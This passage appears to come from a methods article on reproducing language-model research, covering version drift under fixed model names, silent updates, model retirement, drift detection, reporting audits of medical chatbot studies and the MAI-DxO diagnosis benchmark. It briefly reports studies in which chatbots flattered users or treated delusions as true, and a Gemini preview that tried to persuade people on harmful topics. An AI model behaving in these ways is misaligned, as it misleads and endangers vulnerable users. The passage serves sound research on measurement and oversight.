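GPT-4o was at least as sensitive to order as people were, and GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive. Researchers who tested only GPT-4o could reasonably have concluded that language models have this bias about as strongly as people do. If they had tested only GPT-5.2, they could reasonably have concluded that language models have just a weak form of it.

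The extra rating also affected the models differently. It raised GPT-4o's final guilt ratings whichever passage came last. In people, it strengthened the influence of the last passage, raising guilt ratings when that passage was incriminating and lowering them when it was exonerating. GPT-5.2 was somewhat closer to the human pattern, as its ratings rose when the incriminating passage came last and hardly changed when the exonerating one did.

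Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points but didn't remove it. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 barely changed the order of either model's average ratings. Marks and Vollberg had reported that GPT-5.2 accepts only a temperature of 1, so the two studies may have run it with different reasoning settings.

The human participants read the cases in Polish, while the models received them in English, and only the models were told to be helpful assistants. These differences weaken the comparison with people, but they can't explain the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which received the same texts.

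### Wrong, or true of an older model?

A finding was wrong if it fails on the model it describes. The claim that GPT-4 had lost the ability to recognise primes was wrong in this sense, because adding composite numbers to the test undermined it with no change of model. The finding that davinci-003 usually gave the intuitive but wrong answer to the reflection problems is misleading only if someone cites it as a fact about today's language models.

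Telling the two explanations apart requires a new test on the old version. If the company has withdrawn that version, researchers can still check saved outputs for scoring mistakes, but they can't find out how the model would have answered a better set of questions. Either explanation could then account for a failed replication on a newer model, as with several of the techniques that Vaugrante and colleagues tested.

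Precise titles and abstracts can prevent much of the confusion. "Legal Decision Biases in GPT" covers two models whose order effects differed by a factor of three or more, so "Order effects in GPT-4o and GPT-5.2" would have been a more accurate title. In the abstract, researchers should give the dated model versions and the months of data collection, and describe results in the past tense. If a successor came out before publication, they should also say whether they tested it. The present tense is best kept for claims tested on several model generations.

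When researchers revise an article, they should keep the same name for the same model, or explain the change if the company has renamed it. The revised abstract by Chen and colleagues clearly labels GPT-4's 84% with "March 2023" and its 51% with "June 2023", so readers can tell which model each figure describes, even if OpenAI later releases another model under the same name.

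## Changed answers under the same version identifier, and withdrawn models

The March and June 2023 releases that Chen and colleagues compared had different dates in their names, so a careful reader could tell them apart. Version drift, a change over time in the answers obtained under one name or identifier, can occur even when a researcher uses one fixed identifier throughout and the company keeps a promise never to alter the weights behind it. This is because the company's servers do more with a prompt than run the weights.

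### Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August

The supplement to Huang's study of moral dilemmas contains a well-documented example. Huang put matching questions to claude-sonnet-4-6 in June 2026 and again about seven weeks later, in August. Anthropic describes this model name, though undated, as a single fixed release.

The effect of answer order roughly halved when reasoning was switched off, from −0.176 to −0.091. The contrast between "approve" and "oppose" questions was −0.273 both times, so a researcher who tracked only that contrast would have concluded that nothing had changed. The size of the fall is uncertain because it comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons also showed falls of 41% to 48%.

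The model's use of reasoning changed much more. At the low effort setting, it reasoned in 59% of runs in June and in none in August. Raising the effort to maximum didn't restore June's behaviour, because the model then reasoned in 100% of runs. That figure is probably not exact, since it was about 88% at maximum effort in Huang's much larger main dataset. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about a vet.

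Huang collected both sets of answers through a command-line program that adds a short text to every prompt. Only the current date and the program's version number in that text differed between the two months, and it is hard to see why a new date would stop the model reasoning. Huang found no notice from Anthropic about the change in the answers and could not identify its cause.

Some answers change even if nothing has happened to the model. To measure this, Huang sent identical prompts twice to three other configurations:

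| Model | Time between collections | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four weeks | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two weeks | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 85.6% |

Luna's lower figure doesn't have to mean that it drifted. If an unchanged model answers "yes" with probability *p*, the chance that two runs agree is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

With *p* = 0.92, this is about 85%. Luna's average stance on the dilemmas also moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to +1. This much flipping between runs is harmless for a study that compares a model's average with people's, but it matters more if the study compares the model with people dilemma by dilemma.

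### Sudden changes in chat models

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a study of whether chatbots encourage delusions and conspiracy theories, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a far larger change under an undated model name. Moonshot's Kimi K2 played a troubled user for 20 turns, and GPT-5 graded each chatbot reply for negative behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and positive ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

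One of the models was gpt-5-chat-latest, an API name that OpenAI provides for testing the model used in ChatGPT. In mid-August 2025, it showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In early October, it showed roughly the reverse in response to the same 14 opening messages.

The August results came from SpiralBench, an earlier project by one of the co-authors, so a difference in set-up might have contributed to the change. But chatgpt-4o-latest gave about the same results both times, which makes a general fault in the simulated user or the grading unlikely. Kirgis and colleagues write that the version of the model whose results changed had stayed the same. That claim is too strong, because a name ending in "latest" can refer to different releases over time. Microsoft's Azure service lists versions of that model dated 7 August and 3 October 2025, so the most likely explanation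 is that the name had come to refer to a new release.

Testing a chatbot only twice can't show whether its answers changed gradually or suddenly. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) collected answers from five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, using their ordinary chat interfaces. Each configuration scored 40 actions by recent US presidents from −5 to +5 according to their long-term effect on the country, and also scored 15 hypothetical reforms.

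Gradual drift was small, and switching to another model usually changed the scores more than waiting almost a month. For the Claude and Gemini models, two runs of the same model on the same day typically differed by 0.3 to 0.4 points per action. Answers 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points. Different models on the same day differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, except for two effort settings of Claude Opus 5, which were much closer.

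The sudden changes were larger. On 27 September, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat product. The most visible sign was a renamed menu option, but the average size of the scores fell from 3.2 to 2.5 and the chatbot's confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments and gave a later date for the end of its training data.

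Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September. At maximum effort, the share of actions it scored as zero rose from 2.5% to 14%. It returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev chose the five days after seeing the data, which could exaggerate the effect. However, a comparison of all days before the release with all days from 22 September onwards also found a significant difference on 11 of 12 measures.

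Vasilyev did not compare the chatbots with people. A researcher who compared Opus 5 with people that week could have found it unusually undecided about presidents, while one who began a week later would have found it much less undecided, and neither would have had any warning of the change.

### The GPT-4o release that seemed to change completely

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports the most dramatic change under a dated identifier, but the evidence is weak. In Liu's experiment, a program chose at random among 11 prompting strategies, such as working step by step or using analogies. GPT-4o judged whether each answer beat a standard one, and the program gave more weight to strategies that won. Liu then measured how much practice on one type of task changed the weights the program learned on another. A score of 0 meant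 no effect.

The GPT-4o release of 6 August 2024 scored an average of 1.18 over eight repetitions in May 2026. In June, the same procedure gave exactly 0 in all eight. Liu concluded that a silent update by OpenAI was the only plausible explanation.

Exact zeros are suspicious in an experiment with this much randomness, because even a judge with no preferences would leave the weights slightly different each time. The weights would match exactly if they had never changed, for example because the judge's replies did not arrive or the script could not read them.

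Other results in the article have the same all-or-nothing pattern. About 25 of 30 repetitions with one Qwen model scored zero. The overall mean was 0.187, so the other five must have averaged about 1.1. In a separate check, GPT-4o's accuracy came out as zero, and Liu excluded that result as a data artifact.

Liu had sent the May and June requests through an intermediary called api2d. When Liu used another service, DMXAPI, to reach the same dated release on 27 June, the effect came back, with an average score of 1.25 over five repetitions. This should not have happened if OpenAI had permanently changed the release for everyone. The article calls one of the DMXAPI runs an official API replication but says elsewhere that nobody attempted one.

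OpenAI could have made a change and then reversed it, but a fault in the script or at the intermediary fits the evidence better. The difference between May and June is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < .0001), but a broken connection could have caused it.

These explanations make different predictions, which a researcher can check:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The company replaced the weights | The change appears on every route to the model, including the company's own API, and it lasts |
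| The company changed the software around the weights | Only some behaviours or settings change, or the old behaviour returns |
| An intermediary altered the prompts or used another model | The change appears only on that route |
| The researcher's script failed | The saved replies are empty, cut off or unreadable, or a model stored on the researcher's own computer seems to change too |

Researchers can easily overlook a change in their own tools. Huang found that, by default, Anthropic's command-line program sends a question with a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering and with descriptions of 30 tools. An update to such a program could change the prompt without the researcher editing it.

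Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model's weights have changed or only the software around them. In Sonnet 4.6, one bias halved while another stayed the same. A software change could explain this, but so could new weights. The main reason to rule out new weights is Anthropic's promise not to change them under the same version identifier.

### How to detect a change from outside

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a method that researchers can use without the company's help. The researcher sends a fixed set of questions to the model on two dates and compares the answers. Beforehand, the researcher compares two separate samples of answers from one unchanged version. Any difference in this null comparison is noise.

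The null comparison also helps to show how small a change the test can detect. Suppose there are *n* unrelated yes/no questions with one answer to each on each date, and a share *q* of the answers differ between two samples of an unchanged model. By a standard approximation, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of

$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}$$

Answers differed in 2.5% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 14.4% for Luna. A test with 200 questions could therefore detect a shift as small as about 3.1 percentage points in Haiku, but in Luna the shift would have to be about 7.5 points. Detecting a 3.1-point shift in Luna would take roughly 1,150 questions.

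Rewordings of the same question add less information than these figures suggest, because the answers tend to be similar. Kaplan used six wordings of most questions and treated each question, not each wording, as an independent observation.

The same calculation shows that a finding of "no change" may not rule out a real change. If the share of "yes" answers rises by one point in the 200-question test of Haiku, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +3 points. The rise is not significant, but the true change could be as large as three points.

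Averages can also hide changes that cancel out, as they did for GPT-3.5 on the medical exam, so the researcher should also check whether more answers changed between the dates than in the null comparison.

A same-day baseline for model drift can miss variation caused by changes in the prompt. Vasilyev's two runs on the same day listed the presidential actions in the same order, but the order changed every day. Answers on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than answers on the same day. Vasilyev attributes this increase mainly to the new order, since one day's news could hardly change the verdict on an old policy. Counting the whole increase as drift would therefore overstate how much the model changed.

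The collection schedule can cause a similar problem. Huang collected the main dataset one question format at a time, so the later answers came from different formats than the earlier ones, which made it impossible to check the dataset properly for drift. Collecting some answers in every format each day would have avoided this.

To test the method, Kaplan deliberately changed two small open-weight models by training them further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models, not from the AI that graded their answers, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better grader.

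One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A drift test run at one reasoning setting can therefore miss a change that appears at another. Kaplan's experiments don't show how well the method would detect a company's own updates, which might be subtler or affect behaviour that the questions don't cover.

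### What companies disclose

Researchers would need such tests less if companies announced every change. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that offer their own models through an API. Seven of the companies also had a consumer chatbot.

| Practice | Number of companies |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
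| Publishes release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Lists which dated release each undated name currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| States which dated release its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model answering them is the one in its safety report | 0 of 9 |

The release notes covered launches and prices much better than changes to existing models. Only three or four of the nine companies (the article gives both numbers) documented changes in behaviour for each version. DeepSeek recorded that its undated name deepseek-chat pointed to ten successive releases over 19 months.

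Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents. A researcher who records the code can later check whether the files have changed.

Abraham and Bucknall counted what companies publish, not how often they change models without announcing it, so the results don't show how many studies unannounced changes have affected. One person did the scoring, though a second checked the evidence. The table is still a good reason not to treat the lack of an announcement as evidence that a model hasn't changed.

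### When the model is gone

OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024, a little over a year after releasing it. Ullman, Hagendorff and colleagues, and Park and colleagues had all tested this model, and nobody can now repeat or extend their experiments on it. OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a replacement, but that is a different model.

Anthropic gave notice on 19 February 2026 that it would retire Claude 3 Haiku, and did so on 20 April, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Anthropic warns that requests to retired models fail. Claude Opus 4.5 is next, with notice on 23 November 2026 and retirement on 22 January 2027. Both notice periods are 60 days, which may be shorter than a journal's review of an article.

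Other services may keep a model available after its developer retires it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service listed Claude 3 Haiku until 10 September 2026, 143 days after Anthropic retired it. Researchers can still test the model on such a service, though a different host may run it with different software.

Companies sometimes withdraw a model before a study that uses it is finished. Google replaced its Gemini models twice during the design of *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics. The May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro often tried to do this even on extreme topics, and the version Google released in June tried much less often.

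Kirgis and colleagues used chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI withdrew in February 2026, two months before their article appeared. They graded the conversations with the GPT-5 release of 7 August 2025, which OpenAI will remove from its API on 11 December 2026, according to the website Private DevOps. After that, nobody will be able to grade new conversations in exactly the same way.

Companies retire models because keeping them available is costly and complicated. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models limits research, and it has committed to preserving its models' weights. That will help outside researchers only if the company lets them prompt the preserved models.

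### Which claims closed models can support

Michaelov and colleagues accept the use of closed models to show that a system can do a task. They accept their use to measure typical behaviour only if the version stays the same. For comparisons between language models, the answers must also come from the models themselves and not from the components around them. To explain the behaviour, researchers may need token probabilities or access to the model's internal workings, which companies rarely or never provide.

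Studies that compare chatbots with people often move from measuring behaviour, as in "GPT-4 solved 75% of the false-belief tasks", to explaining it by an underlying ability, as in "GPT-4 has a theory of mind". Supporting the explanation takes much more access to the model than the measurement does. Sahin and colleagues could look for the components behind Qwen's answers to false-belief tasks only because its weights were open.

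Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are generally suitable only for showing that something is possible. They think other findings hold reliably only for the runs that produced them. This is too strict where a study has measured how stable a model's answers are. For example, Vasilyev's daily scores support a claim about how Claude Opus 5 judged presidents over a month, including how much its judgements varied.

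One reply is that the products people use are worth studying for their own sake. A study of how ChatGPT affects its users, for example, should test ChatGPT rather than an open-weight model on a university computer. Michaelov and colleagues accept this and recommend that research on the effects of AI on people generally use the systems people have, with an explicit justification. Their article cites the Turing test research of Jones and Bergen, who are among its co-authors, as a valuable example.

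Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that such research should often use the chat product and not just the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. GPT-5 differed less between the two, and in the opposite direction. The exact ratios are uncertain because each condition had only 14 conversations and the human graders agreed only moderately. Still, a study using only the API would have made the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 look much larger than it was for ChatGPT's users.

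Like an opinion poll, a study of a product such as ChatGPT gives a result for a particular period. Researchers can repeat the study next year to see what has changed, but they can't go back and ask last year's ChatGPT another question.

### Open-weight models and their limits

Researchers can go back to an open-weight model if someone has kept a copy. For example, Oh and Demberg could repeat Takemoto's study of moral dilemmas and then test other answer labels only because LLaMa2 was still available. Michaelov and colleagues recommend recording where and when a model was downloaded, storing its weights, and publishing the code and hardware details.

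Large models need expensive computers, so many researchers pay a hosting service to run them. Researchers can't tell from a model's name how the host runs it, though Michaelov and colleagues consider hosting a solution to the problem of changing versions. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI runs OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a compressed number format called MXFP4, while Groq does not disclose which format it uses for the same model. Compression can affect the answers, and Together AI was the only one of seven hosts that disclosed its use. Researchers who run the model on their own computer know which format it uses, but rounding can still differ between chips.

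Open weights also don't reveal a model's training data. Developers often keep that data secret, so researchers may be unable to tell whether it included the test. A few projects, such as Pythia and OLMo, publish their data as well. But researchers interested in ChatGPT would still have to test it rather than rely on results from OLMo.

Researchers can test a stored open-weight model alongside ChatGPT as a control, using the same script and prompts. If both models' answers change between two dates, the fault is probably in the script or the computer. If only ChatGPT's answers change, the researchers have much better grounds for attributing the change to OpenAI.

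## Chatbots and doctors: what published comparisons leave out

Researchers need to know which model a study tested before they can repeat the study or attribute a changed result to a company's update. Many medical articles omit this information. Even carefully reported studies can be hard to repeat, as two well-known comparisons of AI with doctors show.

### Patients' questions on Reddit

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues published a comparison of ChatGPT and physicians in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They took 195 questions that patients had posted on Reddit, each with a physician's reply, and had ChatGPT answer the same questions. Licensed healthcare professionals then judged both answers to each question. According to *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*, the professionals preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and rated its answers significantly higher for quality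 and empathy.

Three evaluators judged each of the 195 questions, which accounts for all 585 evaluations, so the comparison used only one ChatGPT answer per question. Lucky and unlucky answers tend to balance out over 195 questions, so the average is fairly reliable. But one answer can't show how much ChatGPT's advice on a particular question varied, or whether it would occasionally have been dangerous.

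ChatGPT's lead is clear even though the 585 evaluations aren't fully independent. If they were, the 95% interval around 78.6% would be about ±3.3 percentage points. But three evaluators judged each pair of answers. If the three always agreed, there would in effect be only 195 results, and the interval would be about ±5.8 points.

Ayers and colleagues reported that they used GPT-3.5 and entered each question into a fresh session on 22 or 23 December 2022, which is more detail than many later studies give. The date is more useful than the name for identifying the model, because "GPT-3.5" has meant several different models. ChatGPT was then available only through OpenAI's website, which had no temperature setting, so OpenAI controlled everything except the question.

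New evaluators could still judge the original questions and replies, along with any ChatGPT answers that the researchers saved, but nobody can collect new answers from the ChatGPT of December 2022. Its answers averaged 211 words, while the physicians' averaged 52. It is too late to test whether evaluators would have preferred ChatGPT's answers if the prompt had asked for 50 words.

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared Reddit replies tagged as coming from physicians with answers from two newer chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Pro and "GPT-5 Auto" in ChatGPT. Assessors rated the physicians' replies significantly more negatively in nine of ten areas, all except references to sources. The label "GPT-5 Auto" doesn't specify how much reasoning went into each answer, because the "Auto" setting adjusts the amount for each question.

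*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* replicated the original finding with a large online sample instead of healthcare professionals. Participants also rated answers as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of the actual author. Such comparisons therefore have to report what the evaluators knew about who wrote each answer.

The finding may not extend beyond patients' questions. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, healthcare professionals asked about complex drug treatments. ChatGPT's answers were much worse than the physicians' and contained factual errors three to eight times as often.

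In a similar German study, *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, researchers put 100 patients' questions to ChatGPT 4.0 in August 2023, each in a new session. They added a sentence telling it to write as if it were a physician, which could change its answers. They later deleted phrases such as "I am an online chatbot" from the answers, which changed what the evaluators read. The paper's short description of these two steps is useful because someone who knew only that the researchers had "asked ChatGPT" would leave them out and run a different experiment.

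### Five virtual doctors and a gatekeeper

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a much more elaborate comparison, which the journal *Science* published on 22 October. It tested the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a system that makes a language model work like a panel of doctors. The diagnostician, human or AI, starts with a few sentences about a patient and asks questions or orders tests until ready to name the disease. The main test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Antipov (2026), in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, reports these results:

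| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% |
| Physicians with reference works and the internet | 36.1% |
| Physicians without them | 22.3% |

On another 325 cases, from patients admitted through emergency departments, MAI-DxO was right 80.3% of the time and physicians 46.8%.

Most of the lead on the difficult cases came from GPT-5 alone, which scored 42.8 points higher than the physicians who could use reference works. Adding the panel raised the score by another 4.3 points. Access to reference works made a larger difference than the panel did, since physicians who had it scored 13.8 points higher than those who did not.

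These conditions also explain why two accounts of Microsoft's research can give very different impressions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the *Science* article, reported as its headline result that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as physicians. In *Science* it was 2.3 times as accurate. The AI had not got worse, but the 21 physicians in the preprint could not use search engines or other outside sources, partly because the original cases are online. The newer system is 3.7 times as accurate as physicians working under that restriction.

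The study compared MAI-DxO with generalists working alone. Hospitals often give cases this hard to specialists or teams, so the scores don't show how MAI-DxO would compare with either.

The preprint describes the system in some detail. One model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second chooses tests, the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to wasteful spending, and the fifth checks for mistakes. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

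Three other parts of the experiment use language models. OpenAI's o4-mini acts as the gatekeeper, which has the full case file and reveals only what the diagnostician asks for. OpenAI's o3 acts as the judge and scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as correct. Another model helps estimate the price of the tests.

A change to any of these parts could change the score. At first, the gatekeeper returned "Not Available" when a diagnostician requested a test that the published case didn't mention. Nori and colleagues noticed that this reply was a hint, because it showed that the request departed from what the real doctors had done. They had the gatekeeper generate a plausible result instead. A replicator who used GPT-5 and the right diagnostic prompt but kept the original gatekeeper would be running a slightly different benchmark.

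The results also depend on the judge, o3. To test it, physicians marked 56 of the best AI system's diagnoses and 56 from people. They disagreed with o3 on only five of the 112, and thought it too strict in four of those. This is good evidence that o3 marks reliably with that scoring guide, but a newer judge or a pass mark of 5 would need a separate check.

If the panel, gatekeeper, judge and price estimator could each run on two releases of a model, there would be 2⁴ = 16 possible configurations even if the prompts stayed the same, compared with two for a chatbot that answers a single question. Small differences can also build up during a case. The physicians in the preprint averaged 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. If an AI's first question differs between runs, the gatekeeper's reply and everything that follows may differ too.

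The name "MAI-DxO" covers several systems. One variant in the preprint can ask questions but not order tests, another has a budget, and a third, the ensemble, combines the diagnoses of several independent panels. With o3, the ordinary panel was right in 81.9% of cases and the ensemble in 85.5%. Each ensemble diagnosis comes from several runs, so anyone rebuilding the ensemble needs to know how many panels it used and how it chose among their answers.

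The choice of variant can change whether the AI is cheaper than doctors. Antipov reports that the unrestricted system ordered about $5,431 of tests and visits per case, compared with $4,725 for the physicians. With stricter budgets, the system's cost fell to $2,241 at 80.9% accuracy and $1,303 at 79.6%.

In the preprint, the panel raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models by an average of 11 points. Weaker models gained more, while o3 gained only 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Nori and colleagues developed the panel with physicians, using 248 of the cases. It did about as well on the other 56, which they kept hidden until they had settled the method, so it had not simply been tuned to the first 248. But they deliberately kept the comparison prompt minimal, and a more carefully written single prompt might achieve some of the same gain.

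### What Microsoft has disclosed

The preprint gives the minimal prompt in full, including the marks a model must put around a question, a test or a diagnosis. It lists 15 off-the-shelf models from six developers, but names such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o appear without release dates. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that the best results in the later study came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

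The *SDBench* project page, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, links to the code and prompts for the baseline diagnostician, the gatekeeper and the judge. These are the main things needed to reproduce the 78.9% result for GPT-5 alone. Reproducing the panel's 83.2% also requires the five doctors' instructions, the rules for their debate, and the level of certainty at which the panel commits to a diagnosis.

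Access to the cases is more limited. Researchers need a licence to use the journal's cases, and they need training and approval to use a second set based on hospital records. The code comes with five synthetic cases that anyone can use, which are enough to check that the software runs but far too few to check its accuracy.

Someone with the licence could therefore rerun much of the experiment, as long as OpenAI keeps the models available. Repeating the human side would mean recruiting new generalists, deciding what they may look up, and giving them the same gatekeeper. The study by Ayers and colleagues would be much harder for readers to rerun, even though it tested a far simpler system.

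### What three audits counted

Most medical studies of language models disclose less. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 radiology articles published between 30 November 2022 and the end of 2024. All named the model, but they often omitted other details. The audit also compared articles published before and after TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist for medical studies of language models, appeared on 25 July 2024.

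| Detail in the article | All 246 | Before the checklist (124) | After (122) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 27.6% | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date of access | 35.8% | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Number of attempts | 22.8% | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| Settings such as temperature | 16.7% | 13.7% | 19.4% |

(The audit's running text gives 13.8% for the settings.)

Reporting did not improve after the checklist. The only significant change among these details was a 21-point fall in the share of articles with full prompts, partly because more researchers gave examples of their prompts instead of the complete text. The share that gave at least some of the wording fell less, from 77% to 70%.

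This is weak evidence about whether checklists work. An article published in August 2024 was probably finished before the checklist existed, and the audit stops five months after the checklist appeared. Suh and colleagues acknowledge this delay. A fair test would use articles submitted in 2025 or later.

The number of attempts a chatbot gets at each case, and how they are scored, can determine whether it outperforms doctors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly and that each of a chatbot's answers has a 60% chance of being right. With one attempt per case, the doctors do better. With three independent attempts, the chatbot scores 65% if at least two must be right, and 94% if one is enough. In practice, attempts at the same case tend to succeed or fail together, so the differences would be smaller. Of the 51 radiology studies that reported repeating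 their prompts, nine did not explain how they had combined the answers.

Only 47 of the 246 studies in the table compared a model with human readers. Of those 47, only 20 mentioned whether the readers were blinded to the data, although researchers knew how to report this long before chatbots existed.

Hanauer, Chen and Zheng found similar gaps in 173 clinical papers from the year to February 2024 (*Exploring Reproducibility Issues Related to the Use of Large Language Models*). Of these papers, 31 (18%) named the model only as "ChatGPT", and 72 (42%) gave neither a version nor a date of use. Of the 96 papers that used GPT-4, 13 reported settings such as temperature.

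In their audit, Hanauer and colleagues classified the 31 papers that did not specify a version of ChatGPT as studies of ChatGPT 3.5, because that was the main free version at the time. The guess is sensible, but it means that a quarter of the 124 papers they list under ChatGPT 3.5 were placed there by assumption. Anyone who later pools results by model would have to make the same guess.

*Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 16.43% of 286 conference papers gave an exact model version. This doesn't mean software engineers do worse than radiologists at reporting versions, because the audit used a strict definition. A paper had to give a dated release or something equally specific, so a label such as "gpt-3.5" did not count. Hanauer and colleagues did count "3.5" and "4.0" as versions.

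The software engineers reported more in other respects. About 70% of their papers gave prompts word for word, and about 70% gave at least one setting. Programming interfaces probably explain some of the difference in settings, since researchers who write scripts have to think about temperature, while those who type into a website may never see it. Only a quarter of the radiology articles mentioned whether the researchers had used a programming interface.

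None of these audits covers psychology, so we can't use their percentages to estimate how often studies of personality, moral judgement or theory of mind leave out the same details.

### What a missing detail proves

A result can be right even if an omission keeps others from checking part of it. The version of ChatGPT that Ayers and colleagues tested is no longer available, but later studies of patients' questions, with other evaluators and newer chatbots, have had similar results. A result can also be wrong despite good documentation. Chen and colleagues documented their test of GPT-4 well enough for Narayanan and Kapoor to notice that it contained only prime numbers.

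If a paper doesn't report the model version, a failed replication is hard to interpret, because the model may have changed. Nobody can give a newer model the same task if the prompt is missing, and even the original score is unclear without the number of attempts, as the invented diagnosis example shows. A missing temperature setting would matter less for a 40-point lead over doctors than for a claim about how much a model's answers vary.

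Readers can reasonably give less weight to a study that omits its prompts, sampling settings or model version, since its researchers may have tried several prompts and reported only the best. The omission may also be innocent, because conferences limit page counts, websites hide settings, and a missing version may still be in somebody's notes. It is worth asking the researchers, though Rodriguez and colleagues asked about a missing temperature setting without success.

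A gap in the methods section doesn't show that a result is false. To show that, a critic could point to scoring errors in the saved answers, or to a new experiment on the same chatbot version that had a different outcome. If the answers are lost and the version is unknown, no one can confirm or refute the claim.

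## What the cases share, and how to measure each source of variation

A study can fully document its prompt, settings and model version without showing how much the result depends on them. The table lists one result from each of the eight cases.

| Case | What varied | How far the result moved | Did the conclusion change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test, Jones and Bergen | Prompt: persona or none | Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% or 36% of games | Yes with students, less clearly with Prolific workers |
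| Faux pas test, Strachan and colleagues | Prompt: "did she know" or "which is more likely" | GPT-4 went from below people to the expected answer every time | Yes |
| Everyday dilemmas, Cheung and colleagues | Prompt: question reversed | Up to 33.7 points for a model, 4.6 for people | It could, if the gap with people is under about 29 points |
| Political views, Park and colleagues | Prompt: order of the options | GPT-3.5 called itself conservative in 99.6% or 0% of runs | Yes |
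| Simulated survey, Cummins | Prompt, settings and model together | Correlation from −0.40 to 0.78, against 0.26 in people | Yes |
| Criminal cases, Bessis and colleagues | Version: GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 | Order effect of 1.23 or 0.23 points, against 0.84 in people | Yes |
| Scores for presidents, Vasilyev | Date, under one model name | Claude Opus 5 gave neutral scores to 2.5% or 14% of actions | Possibly, but no people took part |
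| Difficult diagnoses, Microsoft AI | Human side: reference works or none | Physicians were right in 36.1% or 22.3% of cases, the AI in 83.2% | No |

Chance variation between runs explains little of any difference in the table. Yet error bars in such studies usually cover only variation among runs, games or participants. They omit variation due to the choice in the second column, because the researchers held that choice fixed.

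The table can't show how often such choices matter. These cases are well known because their results changed, and stable results rarely become well known. Several of the figures are also the largest changes that the researchers found.

### Dividing up the variation

Psychologists had a similar problem with human examiners. A student's essay mark depends on the essay, who marks it and which topic came up. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a way to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Researchers can then use the estimates to work out how many examiners or topics an exam needs.

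The simplest version for a chatbot has one model and two sources of error. Each score is the model's overall average, plus a shift caused by the prompt, plus a shift that differs from run to run. The prompt shifts have variance σ²_prompt and the run shifts have variance σ²_run. If a researcher uses *n_p* prompts with *n_r* runs of each, the average contains *n_p* prompt shifts and *n_p* × *n_r* run shifts, so

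$$\text{error variance} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n_p\, n_r}$$

The standard error is the square root of this. In a hypothetical example, a test is scored from 0 to 100, the standard deviation is 8 points for prompts and 5 for runs, and the researcher can make 100 calls to the model.

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Total calls | Error variance from prompts | Error variance from runs | Standard error |
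|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 16 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
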